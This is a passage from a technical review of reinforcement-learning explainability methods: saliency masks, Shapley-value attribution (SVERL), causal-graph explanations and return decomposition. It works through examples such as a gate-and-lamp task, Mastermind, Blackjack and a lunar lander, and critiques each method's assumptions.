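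The returns are good evidence that stacking helped these agents. The masks are consistent with a memory that failed to retain useful details, but they do not establish the reason. Shi and colleagues suggest that the recurrent layer loses information, or that rare rewards give the agent too little guidance about what to remember. They tested neither possibility, and either could depend on the training method. The experiment therefore doesn't support a general claim that recurrent agents need stacked frames.

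It also compares agents that were trained differently. Measuring how much a trained agent relies on its memory would require altering that memory while the agent plays.

### What a mask establishes

When a TSCI mask succeeds, the pixels it leaves visible are enough for this agent to act nearly as it does on the full image, even with the rest blacked out. The closed-loop tests show that this holds over whole episodes as well as single actions in the games tested. This is stronger evidence than a bright region in a blur map because it comes from running the agent on the selected pixels. The method also works on trained agents, including recurrent ones, without retraining them.

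A mask does not prove that the agent needs each visible pixel or ignores each hidden one. A researcher could test this by using the mask to choose features and then removing them individually and in combination. Masks are a good starting point for such tests because they reduce a large image to a few candidate features.

Preserving an action also doesn't show how a feature affects the return. In the gate task, a mask would keep the lamp, even though switching it from dark to lit does not change the average return. The loss gives no extra weight to important decisions. In Pong, a paddle movement while the ball is far away may make no difference to the score, but the mask has to reproduce it just as closely as the movement that returns the ball.

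The normalised return in the closed-loop tests does not solve this problem, because it measures the effect of the whole mask and cannot be divided among the features. The SSINet experiments went slightly further. Shi and colleagues trained masks with different sparsity settings for the same driving agent and marked the right edge line and the centre line as the features that should matter. They measured the share of these lines that each mask kept and the share of the background that it hid. On four maps, the product of the two shares accounted for 50% to 76% of the variation in the masked agent's return. But because this analysis treats the two lines as a unit, it does not show whether the agent needs both.

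### Criticism of matching actions

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the lines separately in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*. Wenjie Shi, first author of the SSINet and TSCI articles, co-wrote the paper. They kept the U-Net design but rejected action matching, which they think explains the network's computation rather than an agent that pursues rewards. A car might earn the same reward whether it avoids a collision by moving left by 0.12 or by 0.15, so a mask that has to reproduce the exact movement may keep details that don't affect the outcome.

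In Duckietown, a mask trained to match actions highlighted the left and right white lines and the yellow centre line. Yang and colleagues removed each line from the simulator in turn and measured the unchanged agent's return over 100 random seeds. Removing the yellow line made little difference to the return, removing the left line lowered it slightly, and removing the right line lowered it sharply. They concluded that the yellow line was redundant, although the SSINet experiments had counted it as one of the two features that should matter.

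The test used an SSINet-style mask, not TSCI, but the criticism still applies because TSCI is also trained to reproduce the agent's exact actions. The value term in TSCI's loss adds only the network's estimate of future reward.

Yang and colleagues also trained an agent on roads without a yellow line. The action-matching mask still highlighted the yellow line, which they took as further proof that the method finds irrelevant features. This does not follow, because training without yellow lines does not teach a network to ignore them. The line may still have affected the agent's action, in which case the mask correctly identified that effect.

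The last test helps explain why the masks keep the yellow line. The actions of the masked and unmasked agents differed more when the line was removed and less when two more yellow lines were added. Yang and colleagues suggest that the lines help the masked agent locate itself precisely enough to reproduce the unmasked agent's movements. The yellow line can therefore matter for the exact steering while having little effect on the return. Yang and colleagues accept that features found by matching actions help people predict what an agent will do.

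## Which features explain the return an agent earns, not just its actions?

The yellow line in Duckietown affected how a car steered but made little difference to its return. To find which features matter for the return, we have to attribute the return itself to features. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) proposed a framework for this, called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*. They developed it further in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025).

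SVERL separates three things to explain about an agent in a given state. Behaviour is the probability that the agent takes a particular action. The outcome is the expected return the agent earns from that state. A prediction is an estimate of that return, made by the agent's value function or by an outside observer.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference between explaining an agent's actions and explaining its return with a self-driving car that follows road signs. Each sign has an arrow and a distance to the destination. At the first junction, the arrow points right and the car turns right, but the route to the left is equally long. The arrow therefore determines the car's behaviour without affecting the outcome. The car ignores the distance, but an observer could use it to predict the return.

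### The Shapley value

Features usually influence an agent in combination, so we need a rule for dividing the credit between them. SVERL uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for games in which players cooperate. The characteristic function v(C) gives the payoff when only the players in group C take part. With n players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

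The sum runs over every group C that does not include i, and |C| is the size of the group. If the players join one at a time in a random order, φᵢ is the average change in the payoff when player i joins.

For example, a parliament might have 100 members and pass laws by simple majority, with 49 seats each for parties A and B and 2 for party C. No party has a majority alone, but any two do. The second party to join therefore always turns a failed vote into a successful one. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C has far fewer seats.

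Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule with four properties. The values add up to the whole payoff, minus the payoff with no players. Players who always contribute equally get equal values, and a player who never changes the payoff gets zero. When two games are combined by a weighted sum, their values combine in the same way. All four properties are needed. Splitting every payoff equally satisfies the other three but can give a nonzero value to a player who never changes the payoff, so the zero property does not follow from them, contrary to what Beechey and colleagues write.

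### What the agent does when a feature is missing

In SVERL, the players are the features of one state. We then have to decide what the agent would do if it knew only some of them, since a trained network normally expects a complete input. SVERL averages the policy over all the states that match the known features:

π_C(a | s) = Σₛ′ p(s′ | s_C) × π(a | s′)

s_C is the values of the known features in state s. The weight p(s′ | s_C) is the fraction of the agent's visits to states with those values that are visits to s′. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other policy using only the known features approximates the original action probabilities with lower mean squared error.

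The three targets then have these characteristic functions:

| Target | v(C) |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The probability of action a under π_C |
| Outcome | The expected return from s if the agent uses π_C in state s and its normal policy π everywhere else |
| Prediction | The average of the value estimates over the states that match s_C, with the same weights |

The outcome calculation changes how the agent acts and then measures what it earns. The prediction calculation changes only the information available to the person or network making the estimate, while the agent acts as before.

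### The lamp when it is dark

In the gate task, outcome and prediction can have opposite signs. The lamp is the only feature the agent observes, so its Shapley value is v(lamp) − v(nothing).

When the lamp is dark, the gate is open with probability 0.1, so going through earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8 on average. An agent that sees the lamp takes the detour and earns 0. If the agent can't see the lamp, it follows its average behaviour and goes through half the time, because the lamp is lit in half of all episodes. It then earns 0.5 × (−0.8) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.4 on average. Seeing the lamp therefore adds 0 − (−0.4) = 0.4 to the return.

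The predicted return is 0 when we know that the lamp is dark. If we don't know the lamp's state, the predicted return is the average over both cases, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. The lamp is useful to the agent, but seeing it dark lowers the predicted return by 0.4 because it indicates that the gate is in an unfavorable state.

Repeating the calculation for a lit lamp gives:

| Contribution of the lamp to | Lamp dark | Lamp lit | Average |
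|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of going through | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Outcome | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Prediction | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |

Beechey and colleagues prove that contributions to behaviour and predictions always average to zero over the states the agent visits, because they measure deviations from the average over those states. This explains the zeros in the last column. Contributions to the outcome can have a nonzero average, which here is 0.4, the same amount the agent gains by using the lamp to choose instead of choosing at random.

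### Losing a feature in one state or throughout the episode

The outcome function removes features only in state s, but does so every time the agent returns there. One of the 2025 article's grids shows how much this matters. The agent's features are its x and y coordinates, and its reward is -1 for each move and +10 for reaching the goal. From square 1, it should go east to square 2, then north three times.

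In square 1, an agent that knows neither coordinate goes north with probability 6/7, because north is its usual direction. It then stays where it is, loses 1, and has to choose again without its coordinates. It needs seven attempts on average to go east, so its expected return is −7 + 7 = 0, compared with 6 when it sees everything. Knowing x is enough to restore the full 6. Knowing only y raises the probability of going east to 1/3, so the agent needs three attempts and earns 4. The Shapley values are therefore

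φₓ = ½ [(6 − 0) + (6 − 4)] = 4 and φᵧ = ½ [(4 − 0) + (6 − 6)] = 2

If the agent lost its coordinates for one step, it would waste at most one move, and its expected return would fall by only 6/7.

Knowing a feature's value can also lower the agent's return. In square 2, the agent should go north, but knowing only y makes it seem more likely that the agent is in square 1, where it should go east. In square 2, y contributes about −0.17 to the return, while x contributes 0.33.

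Beechey and colleagues also defined a global version in 2023, in which the agent lacks the features in every state. Suppose the lamp agent has to pass two gates in a row, each with its own lamp, and the first lamp is dark. If the agent can't see the lamp in this state only, it loses 0.4. If it can't see either lamp, it loses another 0.4 at the second gate, so the lamp feature contributes 0.8.

A global value still depends on where the agent starts, so it is averaged over the states the agent normally visits. In a grid similar to the one above, this gives 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y. The local version suits questions about one decision, such as whether a car needed to see a pedestrian at a particular moment. The global version is better for deciding which sensor to improve.

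### Why explaining the value function is not enough

Several earlier researchers applied SHAP, a software package for Shapley values, to an agent's value function, which estimates its return. This does not explain the agent's performance, because the estimate is for an agent that still sees every feature. Hiding a feature from the value function therefore does not show how the agent would perform without it.

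Beechey and colleagues use a grid in which the best move is always north to show that a feature can change the predicted return without affecting the return the agent earns. An agent that goes north earns 8 from either of the two bottom squares and 9 from either of the two above them. With no coordinates, the predicted return is 8.5. If y is known to be 1, the agent must be in the bottom row and the prediction falls to 8, so y contributes −0.5 to the prediction. But the agent would go north from there and earn 8 whatever it saw, so y contributes 0 to the outcome.

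The opposite error occurs in Tic-Tac-Toe. If the agent and its opponent both play perfectly, every game is a draw and every state has a value of 0. All nine squares then contribute nothing to the prediction, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block. The outcome calculation gives the highest contributions to the opponent's two squares, because an agent that couldn't see them would often lose by failing to block.

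Explaining the policy does not fully explain the return either. In another grid example from 2023, the x coordinate contributes more than y to the probability of the best move in one square, but the two contribute equally to the return because x also makes the worst move more likely.

### Mastermind, Minesweeper and a taxi

In a small version of Mastermind, the agent has three attempts to guess a two-letter code made of As and Bs, and each wrong guess costs 1. The features are the guesses and clues on the board. Beechey and colleagues followed an optimal agent through one game in which the code was AB:

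| Guess | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA, on an empty board | Empty bottom row: strongly positive | All features: zero | Empty bottom row: strongly negative |
| BA, after learning that one letter was correctly placed | That clue: strongly positive | That clue: strongly positive | That clue: strongly negative |
| AB, with the code now determined | Last guess and its clues: high | The same features: high | The same features: high |

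On the empty board, the outcome contributions are zero because every first guess is equally good. The clue after the first guess resembles the dark lamp. This clue helps the agent choose, but it leaves two possible codes, whereas a clue of zero would have left one.

Minesweeper, with 16 squares as features and about 175,000 states, was close to the limit for exact calculation. In two successive positions, one opened square contributed far more to the return than any other, and it was the only square that could reveal where the second mine was. Some unopened squares that hid mines had negative contributions. Beechey and colleagues suspected the reason was that seeing a square as unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. The outcome values alone could not have established this explanation, but the behaviour contributions were positive, which supports it.

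The taxi example shows how easily a researcher can explain a wrong number. The agent has to collect a passenger and drive to a destination, and it loses 10 points for attempting a pick-up or drop-off in the wrong place. In the 2023 article, the taxi's y coordinate seemed to contribute more to the return than x. Beechey and colleagues gave the plausible explanation that an agent without y might attempt a pick-up in the wrong square. In 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the values for x and y. Their explanation made sense for the feature combinations they had considered, but those were only some of the combinations over which a Shapley value averages.

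### The cost of exact values and how to approximate them

With n features there are 2ⁿ groups, and each characteristic value is an average over the state space. The computation needed for one explanation therefore grows in proportion to 2ⁿ times the number of states. A version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states has 256 × 53 = 13,568 combinations of group and state, which is manageable. A version with 36 features has about 69 billion groups and at least 280 billion states.

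Outcomes are the most expensive target, since each combination of group and state defines a different policy whose return has to be estimated. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, handle all of these policies with a few neural networks. They call the method FastSVERL, and for outcomes it has three stages:

1. A network receives states with randomly chosen features hidden and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities on the full states. It can't tell apart the states that match the visible features, so under squared error it learns their average, which is π_C.
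2. A second network learns the expected return for any state and any group of known features, when the agent uses the first network in the state under explanation and its normal policy elsewhere.
3. A third network learns to output the Shapley values directly. A final correction spreads any remaining difference equally over the features, so that the values add up to the right total.

In the 53-state game, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 at every stage. An error of 0.01 would correspond to a typical mistake of 0.1, which is small compared with the lamp's contribution of 0.4 but could change the order of features with similar values. Errors also carry over from one stage to the next, since networks that learned from an earlier stage's approximations were less accurate than networks that learned from exact values.

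Accuracy in large problems is uncertain because Beechey and Şimşek could compute exact outcome values only for the 53-state game and a seven-state grid. In games with 24 to 36 features, the behaviour networks settled after roughly a million updates each, and larger games needed hardly any more. But the remaining training loss does not measure the error in the Shapley values, because the last network may have learned to explain an inaccurate approximation. Beechey and Şimşek also have no proof that the network for returns converges.

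A variant for explaining behaviour reduces computation by leaving out the first network. Each training step uses the action probability from one randomly drawn matching state instead of an average over matching states. This adds noise, which averages out over training. In the 53-state game, the variant halved total training time and matched the accuracy of training on exact characteristic values. Beechey and Şimşek demonstrated it for behaviour but not for outcomes, where each sample would require an estimate of a return.

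*ReShap* (2026) handles agents with high-dimensional inputs by compressing each state into a short feature vector, recording the agent's action, and producing a simpler policy that is easier to interpret. Its attributions explain the policy's decisions, not the return.

### Two ways to fill in missing features

SVERL averages only over states that match the known features, weighted by how often each state occurs. Statisticians call this conditional replacement. The alternative is to draw the missing features independently of the known ones, for example by taking them from a randomly chosen state. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional method but allow either, and the choice can change which feature gets the credit.

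Take again the agent that looks only at the first of two matching lamps. When both are dark, the contributions to the return are:

| | First lamp | Second lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional replacement | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Independent replacement | 0.4 | 0 |

With conditional replacement, knowing the second lamp is as good as knowing the first, because it reveals what the first lamp shows. Each lamp adds 0.4 if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second, so they share the credit equally. In the road-sign example, the car follows the arrows and ignores the distances, but conditional replacement also gives both equal credit for the turns, because either would identify the junction.

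The main argument for independent replacement is that it assigns no credit to the unused lamp. It can also distinguish an agent that watches the first lamp from one that watches the second, even though the two agents behave identically in normal play. Someone deciding which lamp to repair needs to know which one the agent watches.

Its weakness is that it tests the network on impossible inputs, such as one lit lamp and one dark one. These inputs cause no problem for this agent because it ignores the second lamp. A network that had learned to use both could produce any output when the lamps differ, and that output would affect the Shapley values even though the situation never arises. *ReShap* likewise warns that naive masking can produce states outside the agent's experience and unreliable attributions. Beechey and colleagues add that trained networks tend to use every input a little, so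 the guarantee of zero credit for an unused feature rarely applies.

Conditional replacement is better for finding out what information the agent's behaviour reflects. Independent replacement comes closer to showing which inputs the network uses, provided that the features are nearly independent or the network responds sensibly to unusual combinations. When features are strongly linked, a researcher could treat them as a single player to avoid dividing credit between them without a basis in the data. Beechey and colleagues mention grouping as a way to save computation, but it would also help here.

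### Are these causal effects?

Replacing π with π_C in one state is an intervention on the policy, and the resulting change in the expected return is a causal effect of that intervention. The 0.4 for the dark lamp is the effect of using the lamp to choose an action instead of acting as the agent does on average. For outcomes, then, Beechey and colleagues are partly too modest when they state that Shapley values "do not reveal causal mechanisms".

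That number is only one measure of the effect of the lamp being dark. If someone lit the lamp by hand at that moment, the agent would go through a gate that is probably closed, and its expected return would fall from 0 to −0.8. If someone covered the lamp and the network treated a covered lamp as a dark one, the agent would still take the detour and its expected return would stay at 0. All three numbers are correct, but they compare the agent's normal choice with different alternatives.

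Dividing the effect among several features makes the explanation less causal. The second lamp gets 0.2 under conditional replacement, yet jamming it would have no effect on this agent. A variant of the Shapley value that uses a causal model could assign the credit to the source when one feature determines another. Beechey and colleagues suggest adding it to SVERL, but someone would have to supply the causal model.

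There is even less reason to interpret contributions to predictions as causal. In a dice game, Beechey and colleagues found that a die made a negative contribution to the predicted return exactly when the best policy was to roll it again. They propose that these contributions could help an agent decide what to change. This works for dice because their numbers determine the reward. The dark lamp also has a negative contribution, but switching it on would make things worse.

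An outcome contribution also doesn't measure how much a feature could be worth to an agent that adapts. Suppose the gate is open 70% of the time. The agent with the lamp earns 0.6 on average. A new agent without the lamp would always go through the gate and earn 0.4 on average, so the lamp is worth 0.2. SVERL's substitute policy is built from the original agent's behaviour and goes through only 66% of the time. It earns about 0.26, which gives the lamp an average contribution of 0.34.

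Another limit, identified in *BXRL* (2026), is that SVERL credits a feature only for informing the agent's decisions, so a feature that strongly affects what happens in the environment can get zero credit. If a headwind slows a delivery robot but never changes its best route, seeing the wind reading contributes nothing to the outcome, even though the wind itself may greatly reduce the robot's return. Measuring how much the wind reduces the return requires changing the wind itself.

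## How does an effect travel through the environment and back to the agent?

A headwind slows the delivery robot, so it uses more battery and may have to stop and recharge. The wind can therefore change the robot's later choices even if the robot ignores its wind sensor. Altering the sensor reading would not reveal this effect, because the effect travels through the battery. To trace it, a researcher needs a model of what the wind changes and what those changes lead to. Several methods therefore combine the agent's policy with a causal graph of its environment.

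### Calculating a total effect

Wang and colleagues use a graph of this kind for the irrigation controller. They assume that the links within a state and from one step to the next are already known, and that any feature may influence the policy's action.

The graph shows which variables affect which others, but not how strongly. Wang and colleagues estimate the strengths from recordings of the agent with ordinary supervised learning, assuming additive noise. To score a feature in one recorded step, they recover that step's noise by subtraction, change the feature by δ and recalculate everything downstream with the same noise. The final score averages the results for an increase and a decrease of δ.

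One example has a single step and a policy A = S₁ − 2S₂² + 3S₃ + noise. The second feature depends on the first, S₂ = 2S₁ + noise. At S₁ = 0.5 and S₂ = 0.86, raising S₁ slightly while holding S₂ fixed raises the action by 1 per unit of S₁. But raising S₁ also raises S₂, which lowers the action by 6.88 per unit of S₁, so the total effect is −5.88. The method drops the sign and gives S₁ a score of 5.88, whereas a saliency map would give it a score of 1. Reporting the signs would show that the direct effect raises the action while the total effect lowers it.

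### Irrigation over several days

On one day in the irrigation task, precipitation is 0.07, humidity 0.12, crop weight 0.44 and radiation 0.70, and the controller applies 0.67 units of water. Wang and colleagues report that humidity scores higher with their method than in a saliency map, because humidity also acts through crop weight. We can check how large this difference should be, because the controller follows a known rule:

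irrigation = (radiation² − 0.4 × humidity) × (1.6 × crop weight + 0.2) / 0.6

With crop weight held fixed, a one-unit increase in humidity lowers irrigation by 0.4 × 0.904 / 0.6 = 0.60. According to the simulation's equations, the path through crop weight changes this figure by at most about 0.03, or 5%, because a single day's humidity has little effect on growth. A much larger difference between the two methods' scores probably comes from errors in the learned functions.

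The graph is more useful for precipitation, because the controller doesn't receive it and perturbing the controller's inputs therefore cannot give it a score. In the simulation, each unit of precipitation raises humidity by 0.7, which lowers irrigation by about 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42.

Wang and colleagues follow effects over time by joining copies of the graph, one for each step, with the same functions in every copy. A change on Monday alters Monday's action and Tuesday's state, which alter Tuesday's action, and so on. In the irrigation task, 30% of each day's humidity carries over to the next, so an extra unit of humidity lowers irrigation by 0.60 on the same day, 0.18 a day later and 0.05 after two days. Crop weight carries over almost completely, so an extra unit raises today's irrigation by about 1.2, whether the crop gained it today or several days ago.

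### Is perturbing the input merely associational?

To make a saliency map, a researcher changes the policy's input and runs the policy again. This is an intervention on the observation, and it measures the direct effect of one feature while the others stay fixed. Wang and colleagues instead describe saliency maps as associational, and their formula for a saliency score conditions on a changed feature value rather than setting it.

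Their collision-avoidance experiment shows the difference between such a score and a correlation. A car has to reach the end of a road as fast as possible and stop there. It observes its velocity and its distances from the start and to the end. It accelerates as hard as it can until the distance to the end falls to a critical value, then brakes as hard as it can. The two distances always add up to the length of the road, so they correlate equally strongly with the action, and a method based on correlation would give no basis for preferring either. A saliency map gives the distance from the start a score of zero, because the policy ignores it.

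With Wang and colleagues' causal method, the car's distance from the start and its distance to the end both reach a peak score of 0.502 between steps 303 and 322, around when the car starts to brake. The distance from the start scores as high as the distance to the end because the graph has an arrow from the first to the second. Wang and colleagues argue that this result is more meaningful, since the distance already covered determines how much road is left.

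The total effect is the better measure for changes in the world. If someone pushes the car forward, both distances change and the car brakes at a different moment. The direct effect is better for a faulty sensor or for finding out which inputs the policy uses. If someone tampers only with the reading of the distance from the start, the car brakes exactly as before.

The causal score also depends on an arrow that the data cannot confirm, because two other graphs fit the recordings perfectly too. In one, the distance from the start is calculated by subtracting the distance to the end from the length of the road. This reverses the arrow, so the distance from the start would score zero. In the other, both distances are readings of the car's position. Changing one reading would then not change the other, and only the position would have the total effect.

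A variable can score zero and still have an effect over many steps. The car's velocity scores zero in the current and previous steps, although a faster car reaches the braking point sooner. Changing the velocity in one step hardly moves the car by the next, but a higher velocity held for a hundred steps would put the car much further along the road. The collision test goes back only one step, so it misses this effect. The height of the peak also depends partly on the chosen δ. A larger δ lowers the peak but gives more steps a score above zero.

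### Blackjack and scores based on action values

In Blackjack, the agent either draws another card or sticks, which ends its turn. Wang and colleagues trained an agent and fitted the causal functions to 50,000 games. Adding one point to the hand usually didn't change the agent's choice, so the hand's importance score was zero in most steps, even though the agent plainly uses the hand to choose.

A second score therefore uses the action value Q(s, a) instead of the action. It measures how much Q changes when a feature changes and the other features and the action change in response. By this score, the hand and the dealer's card mattered most in the first step, when the hand was closest to the point where the agent switches between drawing and sticking. Having an ace that could count as 11 mattered most in steps 2 and 5.

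This second score can give a misleading explanation of the action. Wang and colleagues construct a task with the reward 100S₂ + aS₁, where the agent chooses a between −1 and 1. The best choice depends only on the sign of S₁, but when S₁ is 0.5, the score is 100 for S₂ and 1 for S₁. Wang and colleagues recommend the score based on actions as the default and this one as a supplement.

For questions about the return, however, the Q-based score has an advantage because it captures S₂'s large effect on the reward, even though the agent has no reason to respond to S₂. Similarly, the headwind reading contributed nothing to the outcome in SVERL, but a Q-based score could reflect the harm done by the wind itself if the value function takes the wind into account and remains accurate when the wind changes. The score would also have to be signed to show that the wind is harmful.

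Blackjack also shows how an effect can persist. Across four steps, the scores for the hand and the dealer's card stayed roughly constant, because a point added early is usually still there later. Earlier actions scored lower than more recent ones, but the action scores are hard to interpret because if the agent had chosen to stick in step 2, it would have had no decision to make in step 4.

The assumption of additive noise fails here too. Suppose the agent holds an ace and a 4, worth 15, and draws a 6 to reach 21. If it had held an ace and a 5, the same card would have taken the total to 22, so the ace would have counted as 1 and the hand would have been worth 12. A model with additive noise predicts the average new hand from the old one, then adds a noise term. The average hand after drawing is 16.2 in the first case and 16.4 in the second. Even a perfectly fitted model would treat the 4.8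 points between 16.2 and 21 as noise, add them to 16.4, and predict 21.2 instead of 12. Wang and colleagues note that the method can work without additive noise, for example by averaging over all noise values consistent with the recorded step.

### The lunar lander

The most complex test uses a simulated spacecraft with eight state features. Its agent fires one of three engines or does nothing, and has to land on a pad. Wang and colleagues fitted linear functions to about 25,000 steps from 100 landings, then examined one landing in detail:

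| Phase | Steps | Features with high importance |
|---|---|---|
| Free fall | 0 to 70 | Angle, angular velocity, horizontal velocity |
| Adjustment | 70 to 170 | Vertical velocity increases in importance |
| Touchdown | From 170 | Horizontal position and velocity |

These results make sense, but a saliency map gives similar ones. The two methods differ only for the spacecraft's position and angle, which affect whether its legs touch the ground. The other features have only a direct path to the current action in the graph. The small difference may also be inaccurate, since a linear function can predict a fraction of a contact, while a leg either touches the ground or doesn't.

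The experiments show that the causal method can include indirect effects, but the lunar lander gives little evidence that these effects change the explanation much. To check the method's prediction independently, one could move the spacecraft in the simulator, let the simulator's physics determine how the legs respond, and compare the agent's new action with the predicted one. Using the simulator would also remove the need to learn the functions, but the learned model is harder to replace for a system that we can only observe.

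### Graphs drawn by hand

The method's most demanding requirement is a correct graph. Wang and colleagues suggest obtaining it from background knowledge or from algorithms that search for causal structure in data. Such an algorithm may be unable to determine an arrow's direction, as with the two distances in the collision task. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that an explanation method based on a structural causal model gave 82% more stable explanations, but stability doesn't show that the graph is correct, because a method with a wrong graph can produce the same error every time.

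In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) introduced an earlier approach called action influence models. These models use hand-drawn graphs to explain an action by what it leads to, and each arrow in the graph belongs to an action. For a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, Madumal and colleagues drew a graph with nine state variables and four actions, then used regression during training to learn how each action changed the variables.

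To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the method follows the arrows from that action to the variables that directly produce reward, but reports only the first and last links. To answer "why not barracks?", it compares this chain with the one for building barracks. For example, the agent has one supply depot, whereas the model associates building barracks with having three. The resulting explanation is that the agent builds a supply depot because having more of them helps it destroy more units and buildings.

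Madumal and colleagues tested these explanations on 120 people who watched StarCraft II agents. According to the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the explanations significantly improved people's satisfaction and their predictions of the agent's actions, but not their trust.

However, the graph contains no function for the policy. It shows that supply depots help to destroy enemy units, which is true whatever made the agent build one. An agent that chose its actions at random could receive the same explanation, because its policy affects the model only through the experience used to fit the functions. Action influence models therefore describe how actions lead to reward, whereas Wang and colleagues trace how features lead to actions.

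### Graphs learned from experience

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) used statistical tests to build the graph instead of drawing it by hand. They draw an arrow from a current feature or action to a feature of the next state if the two remain dependent when all other current features and actions are known. Neural networks then learn the strength of each arrow, and the method simulates several steps ahead to find chains of arrows that end in a reward.

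The proof that the tests give a sound graph assumes that the features of the next state are independent once the current state and action are known. This assumption excludes the links within a state that Wang and colleagues consider essential. The tests can also miss causes when features are redundant. In the collision task, neither distance adds information when the other is known, so the tests would detect no effect of either one on the car's next position. Granger's definition fails in the same way when two series are exact copies.

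*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) uses regression instead of independence tests. Experts first choose a small set of meaningful variables. For the strategy game MicroRTS, these are the numbers of each side's units and buildings. The method replays many games and, for each pair of variables, predicts the change in the first from the current values of the second and all the remaining variables. It then estimates the second variable's effect by comparing the predictions when that variable is higher and when it is lower. If at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign, it draws an arrow.

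A separate graph for each game situation shows the strength of the effects at that moment. In one situation, the number of the agent's ranged units had an effect of −0.88 on the number of its heavy units, and the reverse effect was −0.55. The two arrows form a loop, which one expert found confusing until the experimenter explained that the units compete for the same resources.

In games with many units, an action influence model, which assigns each arrow to an action, may show only that attacking units damage the enemy's base, which anyone could learn from the rules. CausalXRL can describe strategies because it compares unit numbers. In MicroRTS-Lite, it built its graph in 0.5 seconds, while two methods based on independence tests took 7.4 and 20.9 seconds.

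To check whether the graphs reflect the agents' behaviour, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller used them to predict actions. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Task | Variables | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

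CausalXRL did best in three of the four tasks. But it predicts with a sum of many regression trees, which is more flexible than a linear model or a single tree, so the improvement could come from that flexibility and not from the graph. Testing the same sum of trees without a graph would show whether the graph helps.

Accurate predictions also don't establish that the arrows are causal. The method assumes that the chosen variables include every confounder. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller justify this by saying they include all relevant state variables, but a full MicroRTS state has 16 × 16 × 27 = 6,912 entries, which include the units' positions and health. For example, the agent might build heavy units mainly when the enemy's army is already badly damaged. The number of heavy units would then predict enemy losses even if the new units never fought. The researchers added elapsed time as a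 variable, which removes confounding by the stage of the game but not by the enemy's health.

They also simulated one intervention, building more heavy units, which according to the graph would reduce the enemy's heavy units. In the simulation, one of the new units did destroy an enemy heavy unit. This is the right kind of test, but confirming the effect would require many simulated games with and without the extra units.

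In a small study, eight experienced players each answered prediction questions with and without the causal graphs. They got 8 of 8 right with the graphs and 4 of 8 with SHAP values and access to earlier game states. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller treat the study as exploratory and describe the graphs as simplified models of the agent's behaviour, not as a record of its internal reasoning.

### Finding the sources of reward from returns alone

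The methods so far mostly follow effects to an action. To follow them to the return, we need to know which features produce reward, but sometimes the agent receives only a total score at the end of an episode. In *Interpretable Reward Redistribution in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) developed generative return decomposition for this case. They assume that each step has an unseen reward that depends on some of the state features and actions, and that these rewards add up to the return.

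Suppose a robot's reward in each step is w₁ × distance + w₂ × energy used. In one episode it travels 10 metres, uses 4 units of energy and gets a return of 16. In another it travels 6 metres, uses 8 units and gets a return of 4. Only w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1 fit both episodes, so we can calculate the reward in every step without observing any of these rewards.

Generative return decomposition trains a neural network to predict a reward for each step by minimising the squared difference between the sum of these predictions and the actual return. A mask with a 0 or 1 for each feature and action selects which of them the network receives. Other masks do the same for a network that predicts the next state. Training also penalises each input that the masks let through, which tends to remove inputs that don't improve the predictions.

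The method then gives the policy only the features that affect the reward, either directly or through later features. If the position of a robot's leg affects its speed, and its speed affects the reward, the policy receives both. The policy also learns from the reward predicted for each step instead of from the final score.

### What the proof requires

Zhang, Du and colleagues give a proof that the causal links, the reward function and the dynamics are identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine them. Their assumptions include:

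- The recordings contain the full state and all actions, with no hidden confounders.
- Features do not affect each other within the same step.
- The links and functions stay the same over time.
- The noise is additive and independent from step to step.
- Variables are independent only where the graph requires it, so effects never cancel out exactly. This is called faithfulness.

The gate task shows why hidden variables matter. Going through the gate earns 0.8 on average when the lamp is lit and −0.8 when it is dark. If the recordings included the lamp but not the gate, the learned reward function would use the lamp, although the reward depends on the gate. If the recordings also included the gate, the method could drop the lamp.

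The proof represents the reward as a weighted sum of known functions and finds the weights by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Ridge regression always gives a unique answer, but it may not be the true one. Recovering the true weights also requires the functions' episode totals to vary independently of each other, which the proof doesn't establish. For example, if the robot always used exactly one unit of energy per metre, the returns would determine only w₁ + w₂.

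Some rewards cancel out over an episode and leave the return unchanged. Suppose a robot starts and ends every episode at its depot. Adding a reward of +1 for each metre it moves away from the depot and −1 for each metre it moves back would not change any undiscounted return. No number of recorded returns could then show whether the reward function includes these terms. The faithfulness assumption can exclude some cases of this kind, but the conclusion then rests on the assumption rather than the data.

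### Tests on simulated robots

Zhang, Du and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robots that received only a total score at the end of each episode. The robots learned faster and reached higher scores with it than with the earlier methods tested. HalfCheetah, a running robot, scored about 15,000, compared with about 12,500 for the best earlier method. The four-legged Ant scored about 6,500, compared with about 6,000. Scores fell when the policy received all the features instead of only the selected ones, which suggests that the selection helped.

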